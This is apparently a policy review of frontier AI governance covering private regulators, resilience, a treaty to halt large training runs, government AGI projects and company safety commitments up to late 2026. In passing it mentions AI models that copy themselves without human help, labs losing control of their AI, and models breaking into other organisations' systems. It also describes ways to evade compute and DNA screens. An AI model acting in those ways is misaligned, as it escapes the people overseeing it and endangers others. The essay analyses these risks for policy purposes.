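Fathom is a non-profit that promotes IVOs, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. It argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". But developers would typically choose and pay the IVO that grades them, which AI Frontiers considers a key design flaw. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

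Ball's answer is that if a private body overlooks serious failings, the commission can revoke its licence, and every company it certified loses its legal protection. Careful companies would then avoid a lax regulator, because they could lose their protection over another customer's failings. But officials may hesitate to use such a broad penalty. If two bodies each certified half the frontier companies, revoking one licence would expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

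The government also has to notice when a regulator is lax, and if disasters are rare, it can't do so just by waiting to see whether they happen. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a disaster among its customers at 0.2% a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 2%. The strict regulator has a 99% chance of going five years without a disaster, but the lax one has a 90% chance. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark say governments lack.

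Private regulators still need a public supervisor whose officials understand the technology. Checking a handful of regulators is probably easier than checking every model, and the government can draw on private money and talent. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a company loses its own money. That would improve the incentives, but an insurer can misjudge the risk of a rare disaster for years before it loses anything.

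### Resilience

A different view puts less weight on what the companies do and more on society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A model might design a promising drug in a day, for instance, but the drug would still need years of clinical trials before doctors could prescribe it.

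Kapoor and colleagues want governments to do more than Thierer does, who mostly wants them to keep out of the way while companies innovate. They call for serious reform of institutions, including the ones that govern, and for building defences that may never be profitable. They share some of his doubts about controlling the technology, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. But they conclude that society should prepare for those models, which could mean a lot of public spending and new law.

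Ball's description of biosecurity in his interview with Wiblin shows how such defences could work. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and screen the sequences they request. A determined attacker might evade a screen for sequences above 50 units by ordering pieces of 49 and joining them. So health officials also need to detect an outbreak early, and manufacturers need to be able to produce vaccines quickly. None of these layers is reliable alone, but the attacker has to get past all of them, and most of them work even if the attacker used an open-weight model that no company can withdraw.

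Slow adoption of AI by institutions doesn't protect people from every risk, though. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital tomorrow, even if the hospital takes years to start using AI in its wards. Some institutions are also adopting AI quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is doing so faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

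Resilience may already be less neglected than Kapoor and colleagues suggest. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience. Turning that money into working defences will take time. Defenders also need advance warning, and with Mythos they got it because Anthropic chose to hold the model back.

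## The cases for governments to halt advanced AI or to build it themselves

Resilience works only if defenders can keep up with attackers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) don't expect them to, arguing that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, cost far less than any defence against them, and that attackers may have a dangerous head start even where defenders eventually win. They don't trust regulation either, because no regulator knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. They want governments to stop everyone from building one, potentially for decades. Others who take the technology just as seriously think the government should build it.

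### Stopping the largest training runs

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI. One of them, Peter Barnett (not the forecaster Matthew Barnett), has since examined how governments could lose the chance to carry out the group's proposal. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), he asks whether governments could still halt AI if they later decided they had to, without calling for a halt now.

The regime he describes comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. States would forbid training runs above a compute threshold and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, where hardware checks and inspectors could detect a forbidden run. They would track new chips from the factory so that only monitored sites receive them. They would also restrict some research, mainly work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or lets developers split a training run between distant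 sites. Each state would let the others verify its compliance, because no government is likely to keep complying for long if it suspects a rival of cheating.

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody may have a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Anyone trying to evade the ban would therefore have to train for about two years or use a larger cluster, which is easier to detect.

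Barnett concentrates on training because it is much easier to control than the use of a finished model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government that deleted a dangerous model after training could hardly prove to a rival that it had destroyed every copy, because the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

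People could keep using existing models under this regime, because Barnett doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, could substantially help to develop such a model, or could be modified to do either. If Amodei is right that AI models are speeding up AI research, some models of late 2026 may already meet the second condition. Governments would then have to monitor how people use models, even on small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

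### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make a halt harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | What could happen | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | States can't find existing chips or track new ones, or someone defeats the monitoring. | None |
| Threshold | Developers learn to train across many small sites, restrictions on research fail, algorithms keep improving, or a new approach needs far less computation. | Better algorithms and new approaches |
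| Dangerous models | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can run and copy itself without human help. | All three |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspections or won't punish cheats, or relations between the powers change. | None |

The developments Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or copies of software. Governments can seize chips and politicians can change their minds, but nobody can erase knowledge of a better way to train a model. These ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he isn't entirely consistent about hardware. In his table he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but in the text he writes that their widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

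Chips are already spreading, both legally and illegally. Barnett cites a CNN report from March 2026 that American prosecutors had charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, and a Reuters report that the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. But governments probably still have time to act, at least on hardware, because a fairly small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips.

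Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett wants governments to prepare early. He recommends chips that report their own location, export controls that keep chip-making concentrated, research on monitoring, mandatory reports from developers about dangerous capabilities, and talks between the United States and China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has a similar aim and describes the technical and legal mechanisms for a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a threshold.

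These preparations are much easier to defend than a halt because they leave governments free to decide later. Officials could also use them to slow development or to require certain safety methods. But they have drawbacks. For example, Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make universities and start-ups more dependent on some of the companies that governments are trying to restrain.

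### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model dangerous enough to ban takes 100,000 chips to train today.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
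|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | About 33,000 | About 11,000 | About 8 years |
| 60 times | About 1,700 | About 28 | A little over 2 years |

This calculation assumes that chips don't improve, that every training run takes equally long, that progress is steady, and that the savings apply fully to the dangerous ability. Better chips would make the number needed fall faster, although the draft treaty allows for this by measuring clusters in H100s. A cheat could also use fewer chips for longer. If the original run takes three months, 16 chips could do the work of 28 in just over five months. But a small cluster may not have enough memory to train a very large model, and Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible safeguard.

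The difference between the two rates matters more than these details. The limit of 16 chips would remain useful for most of a decade at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it would fail in less time than diplomats usually need to negotiate a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, began the START talks on nuclear weapons in 1982 and signed the treaty in 1991.

The lower rate is probably the better guide. The estimate of 60 comes from a MIRI blog post about "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly it becomes cheaper to match what another model can already do. Followers can copy methods that the leader had to discover. Under a halt, nobody would have built the dangerous model yet, so anyone violating it would have no leader to copy.

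Even the lower rate would eventually make the threshold ineffective, so the regime also has to restrict research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they think that without it ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the lower rate. Governments might get no warning of another such jump.

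Verifying the restrictions would mean checking on people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for the sudden recruitment of many of them into a secret programme. If AI systems learn to do the research, monitoring human researchers will be much less effective.

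### Objections to a halt

The most obvious objection is that a halt would sacrifice the benefits of better AI. Barnett replies that people could go on using existing systems, and Scher and colleagues would also make exceptions for specialised ones, such as self-driving cars. People would still lose the benefits of stronger general models. If such a model would have led to a cancer drug ten years sooner, many patients would die because of the halt.

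Whether a halt is worth its drawbacks depends mostly on the chance of disaster. Scher and colleagues base their case on a 10% chance of human extinction, which they consider plainly unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, a minority of respondents from top AI conferences (38%) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably oppose a halt lasting decades and still support most of Barnett's preparations.

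A second difficulty is that a rival might refuse to join, or join and cheat. Barnett agrees that one state can't restrain AI for long alone. He points out that the Americans and Soviets accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under START despite their deep distrust. Satellite images, electricity use and sales records could help detect cheating where armies won't admit inspectors. He also argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would be frightened enough to punish cheats, in extreme cases by force.

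START is an encouraging precedent, but its inspectors mostly had to count missiles and bombers, which are much harder to hide than a few dozen chips. The threat of force isn't very believable against a country with nuclear weapons. The agreement could probably work without a small country, but not without China or the United States. Scher and colleagues largely accept this, since they want those two countries to lead the agreement and persuade or pressure the rest to join.

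States can also leave a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) addresses this problem, and its precedents include the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, from which the United States withdrew in 2002. A state that left an AI halt would still have its chips and could soon resume training. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips and their supply chain instead, which might give other countries a decade or more to respond. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI.

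Barnett and his colleagues don't claim that any of this is politically likely soon. Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for their treaty and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. In May 2026, Trump hesitated over even a voluntary testing scheme, telling reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Associated Press, 2026). He soon signed a version of it, but letting officials test a model for 30 days is a much smaller step than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

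### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "IV. The Project", part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast. He reasoned that officials would not leave superintelligence to a start-up once they understood that a lead of a few months could decide a war.

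He expected the government to act slowly at first and then suddenly speed up. In early 2020, American officials played down Covid-19, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. The change took longer with the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941.

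Aschenbrenner thought the leading companies might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that worked for the Defense Department roughly as Boeing does, so the military wouldn't necessarily employ the researchers. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for trillions of dollars of chips and power. He hoped that Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies would join.

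A project like this would address two problems that companies find hard to solve. The first is keeping secrets. Aschenbrenner thought that no private company could protect its model weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them a priority, and that a company would need help from American spies, strict vetting of staff and physical protection for its data centres. The second is the rivalry between companies. A merged laboratory could spend three months of its lead on safety without losing to another American company, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with fewer teams is usually safer. Congress could also authorise the merger, which would remove the antitrust problem.

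He doubted regulation could do the same job. He imagined a year of very rapid progress in which someone had to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay the next training run while a rival caught up. Safety standards that take years to write wouldn't help much with that decision. He also thought an elected government should control such a powerful technology, though this would concentrate power in the government instead.

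Security is the most persuasive argument for governments to build advanced AI themselves, but a government could instead set strict security requirements for private laboratories and help meet them, as it does with companies that build fighter jets. Secrecy can also fail in state projects, as it did when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. A merger would end the race between American companies, but foreign developers would still be competing and might speed up in response.

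### National and multinational laboratories

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the US government could begin a national project by nationalising the existing companies, starting its own laboratory or forming a partnership with industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between companies and several allied governments.

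| Design | What it could solve | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalised companies | Rivalry between them, and uneven security | The state must compensate owners, and staff can resign. |
| New state laboratory | The government's reliance on company expertise | Companies keep racing unless the state also restrains them. |
| National partnership | Rivalry and security, without replacing existing staff | Companies keep much of their influence over decisions. |
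| Allied partnership | The same problems, plus rivalry between allies | More governments have to agree and keep the secrets. |

The allied proposal compares the options on seven criteria, including security, legitimacy and feasibility. It finds company projects the most feasible, since they already exist. It questions whether one country could legitimately make decisions that affect all of humanity. An allied project would be more legitimate, and it would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company's. That ranking seems plausible, but in practice much would depend on whether the American government let its allies stop a training run or only asked them to help pay for it.

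CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a common template for multinational research. It shares costs well, but it also publishes its results, which an AI laboratory that feared the theft of its models couldn't do.

A government project would need many of the same controls as a halt. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a project could take over so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, in effect banning everyone else from doing so. Aschenbrenner likewise wanted the project to enforce limits on other countries. Scher and colleagues, who argue for a halt, suggest that states might require a cautious, globally monitored project before they end the halt.

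The main disagreement is therefore about whether anyone yet knows enough to build superintelligence safely. Guards and vetting can stop a spy from stealing a model, but they don't help researchers understand how it will behave. If the MIRI researchers are right about how little anyone understands AI, a government laboratory would lose control of its AI much as a private one would. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also warns that a project run without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

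### Money, talent and openness

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, which each cost 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive year, or about $100 billion today. The single trillion-dollar computing cluster that Aschenbrenner imagined would cost as much as ten years of spending at that rate.

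The Manhattan Project also didn't have to buy out an existing industry. A government that nationalised the AI companies would have to pay their owners and then cover any losses. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of half that. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The analogy does make the finances of a takeover look simpler than they would be.

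Researchers may be harder for a government to get than money. Aschenbrenner expected them to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, windowless secure offices and less freedom to leave. Many AI researchers in America were born abroad, and some would not get a security clearance. Others could take a well-paid job elsewhere. Physicists went to Los Alamos during a world war, but a government would find it much harder to ask for the same sacrifice in peacetime. A partnership that left researchers with their present employers would lose fewer of them, but it would also be harder to secure.

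Secrecy would also shut out the outside researchers who find flaws in models. The US government has already become more secretive about AI, even without a national project. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans in August 2026 to publish the model evaluation framework it was reviewing with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Aschenbrenner noted that Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project.

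### What governments have done since 2024

No major government has halted frontier development, and the United States has not publicly started anything like Aschenbrenner's project. In 2024, however, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest in name to a government project to build advanced AI. According to the American Institute of Physics's science-policy service, the order called for an AI platform that would use federal data to train scientific models and automate research, but committed no money. In July 2026, officials announced more than $5 billion for it across more than 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis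 Mission* (2026) lists work on childhood cancer, the electricity grid, new materials and nuclear weapon components, but doesn't mention building a general-purpose frontier model.

Genesis relies on companies for some of its AI. Its partners promised over $800 million of support, including computing power and access to foundation models, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). The $5 billion is only a twentieth of what the peak year of a Manhattan Project would cost today.

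State ownership of AI companies has become more respectable, mostly as a way to share their profits. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and have votes and seats on company boards. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, an arrangement he called "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg reports that the Cato Institute, a think tank, had already counted government stakes in roughly 20 private companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a merger of corporate and government power.

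OpenAI's Sam Altman had privately suggested a public stake to officials before Sanders announced the bill. By July he was suggesting 5% of each leading company, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. A 5% stake would bring in money if the companies did well, but it wouldn't let officials decide what they train. Sanders's bill could give the public real influence. That autumn the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wanted to go further than the bill. Around the time Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Hornstein wrote in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that the various plans for a public stake were still only proposals.

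The government mostly made agreements with AI companies rather than taking them over. After Mythos, the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies cooperated partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

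| Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration, such as autonomous hacking, alarms officials. | Mythos did this in April 2026. |
| Around 2026 or 2027, Washington seriously considers a Manhattan Project for AI. | Politicians openly discuss public stakes, but mostly to share the profits. |
| The leading companies merge into a national effort. | They remain separate and still compete. |
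| Congress provides trillions for chips and power. | Companies pay for most of the construction. |
| The project is under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. | There is no public sign of one. |

Aschenbrenner correctly predicted what would frighten officials and roughly when, but so far they haven't responded as he expected. They asked for early access to models and left the companies in charge. He could still be proved right, since his deadline is the end of 2028 and his account of the atomic bomb's history includes two years of weak early efforts. A secret project is possible, but it would be hard to hide a trillion-dollar computing cluster or the disappearance of several hundred well-known researchers.

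His forecast is also loose enough that he could too easily claim it came true. He allowed for a project that was private in name only, so someone could call the testing agreements an early version of it. A fairer test is whether government officials decide which models the companies train and when they release them. By that standard, the project had not begun by December 2026.

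## Do company safety promises hold under competition?

Governments have mostly left the companies in charge of safety, so a lot depends on whether the companies keep their promises. They made the three main sets in 2023, 2024 and September 2026. So far they have been fairly good at publishing documents and running tests. There is much less evidence that any company would stop work on a profitable model because it had promised to.

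### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to red-team their new models, share what they learned about dangers with governments and each other, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. The last two promises, on research into social risks and on using AI against problems such as cancer, were so broad that a company could hardly break them.

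Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 smaller ones, using phrases from the White House text. For each smaller promise, they gave a company one point if material it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had kept the promise, and none otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 cases, covering 16 companies, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

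The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

These scores are only a rough guide to behaviour. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to disclose it, and would then have scored zero. Other scores are too generous. For example, companies that made no audio or image models could get full marks for labelling the output of such models.

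Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the promises better. If so, the promises may have changed the companies' behavior very little.

Public documents also don't show what managers do in private. OpenAI had the highest score of the 16, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that senior people there dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems.

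### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments went further. Each company promised to decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable and, if it couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later reached 20.

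The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). Nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 companies, including all three Chinese signatories, still hadn't published one, though this was probably the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria, based largely on how industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. This is a harsh standard for such a young industry. Still, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without devising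 new practices.

The promise to stop is often the most weakly worded. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause, and OpenAI's leaders kept the right to accept whatever risks remained. Some frameworks also tie a company's caution to that of its competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so another company's equally dangerous model could free Meta from this limit. If several companies have rules like this, one company's carelessness can lower the standard for all of them.

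Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards, but its August version said only that it "may" give outside testers some documents. Google DeepMind dropped details of how it would monitor models after release. It also added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Neither company clearly justified the changes. The study covers only what companies wrote, so their actual precautions may have stayed the same or even improved, but outsiders had weaker commitments to hold them to.

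### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version, which removed the commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This is very close to the argument that only governments can restrain the race, and it came from the company most associated with safety. Anthropic's earlier policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

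Anthropic may well be right that pausing while competitors continue would achieve little, but then nobody should have relied on its promise to pause. A company loses most by pausing when a competitor is close behind, which is nearly always the case at the frontier.

Anthropic still showed some caution after dropping the promise. Two months later, it withheld Mythos from public release, although no pause commitment required it to. But withholding a finished model is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, because the company can keep building the next one.

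On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Such a mixed group probably didn't agree on what Anthropic should have done instead, and their signatures are better evidence of lost trust in the company than of danger from its models.

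### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Mascellino describes four layers of protection. The company's own controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it gets into systems it shouldn't. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them. The layers are meant to stop a manager from releasing a model early without convincing people who don't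 depend on that manager.

This would be a real change for most of the signatories, at least judging by their written frameworks. In Stelling and colleagues' study, OpenAI was the only one of the six whose framework described a strong board risk committee. The frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal audit.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The government's AI task force has since used tougher language, telling companies to report incidents and warning that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

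Existing law might give the accord a little force. The Federal Trade Commission has often sued companies for breaking published privacy promises, on the grounds that doing so deceives customers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. It is unclear whether a court would treat a safety promise made to a president the same way.

The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committee's deadline is less firm, since the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

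Companies could meet all these deadlines without making any model safer. The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. It also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) worries that a company could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or keep the most serious risks out of the audit. These gaps are real, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may do them.

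### Which promises have become law

California's SB 53 requires large frontier companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies to manage the systemic risks of their most capable models, and they can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but both must still obey the Act.

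| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Minimum internal standards | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Give one to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Internal checks | A dedicated team | Describe them in the framework | Describe them in the framework | Assign clear responsibility for risks |
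| Outside review | An external auditor or evaluator | Disclose any use of outside assessors | Disclose any use of outside assessors | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| Board oversight | An independent committee | No specific duty | No specific duty | Assign oversight at a senior level |
| Serious incidents | No duty in the accord itself | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
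| Unacceptable risk | No duty to stop | No duty to stop | No duty to stop | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The promises about paperwork have mostly become legal duties. California and the EU now require a framework from companies that promised in Seoul to write one, and the promise to share information about dangers has partly become a duty to report incidents. If companies keep the accord's voluntary promises on outside audits and board committees, they will do more than either American state requires.

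The promise to stop has fared much worse. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this, but the company itself makes the first judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban before the Act became final.

The American fines are also tiny. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so it could easily earn more than the fine by releasing a model one day early. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. That is enough to affect a release decision if officials can detect the violation and are willing to impose the fine. The European Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026.

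Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks can also encourage them to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53, and a company can hardly violate a statement that it "may" do something. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, when California's legislature was about to pass SB 53. A cautious lawyer would probably have recommended the same changes because of the bill, though nothing shows that it was xAI's reason.

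SB 53 partly remedies this by requiring a large company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company can still weaken a promise, but it is harder to do so quietly. Much therefore depends on how California applies the law, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

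### Preparing for law, or putting it off

Supporters of voluntary promises can point to how quickly they spread. Twelve companies had published frameworks within about 18 months of the Seoul summit, and by then both the EU and California had made frameworks part of their rules. Companies can also test a practice before lawmakers have to write it into law. The accord mentions possible future laws. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) largely welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain open.

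Climate reporting developed in a similar way. Companies first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then followed a common framework, which governments later built into mandatory standards. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that after Britain made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. This is good evidence that disclosure can change behaviour, though in this case the disclosure was compulsory.

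The less favourable view is that companies keep their safety promises only until doing so hurts their business. The main evidence is that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and explicitly gave competition as the reason. Google DeepMind's provision about competitors' risks is also consistent with this view. Companies also tend to leave the most awkward subjects out of their voluntary disclosures. Saeri and colleagues read public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers among them acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Almost no company mentioned the danger of neglecting safety in a race with competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't in the sample because neither had listed its shares.

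Both views are partly right, because they are about different promises. A company can publish a framework or hire an auditor without losing much to its competitors, so these promises spread easily and lawmakers can copy them. But a company that promises to stop could lose the lead. The evidence that such promises fail is still limited, consisting mainly of one company's decision and a lot of evasive wording. There is even less evidence that they hold, and the accord contains no promise to stop.

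The accord is therefore useful mainly if a law follows it. Dario Amodei called it only "a start" on the day he signed it, while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress agrees with Sacks and decides that no law is needed, the accord could delay binding rules.

### Evidence that would settle it

The auditors' reports under the accord could provide much better evidence than anyone has now, if the companies publish them. Existing studies mostly score documents, whereas an auditor can check whether staff ran the tests and what managers did with the results. If an auditor reported a serious failing and the company accepted a delay to fix it, that would count strongly in the companies' favour. But the auditor has to be free to publish bad news. In Stelling and colleagues' study, all 12 companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators report independently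 and without suppression.

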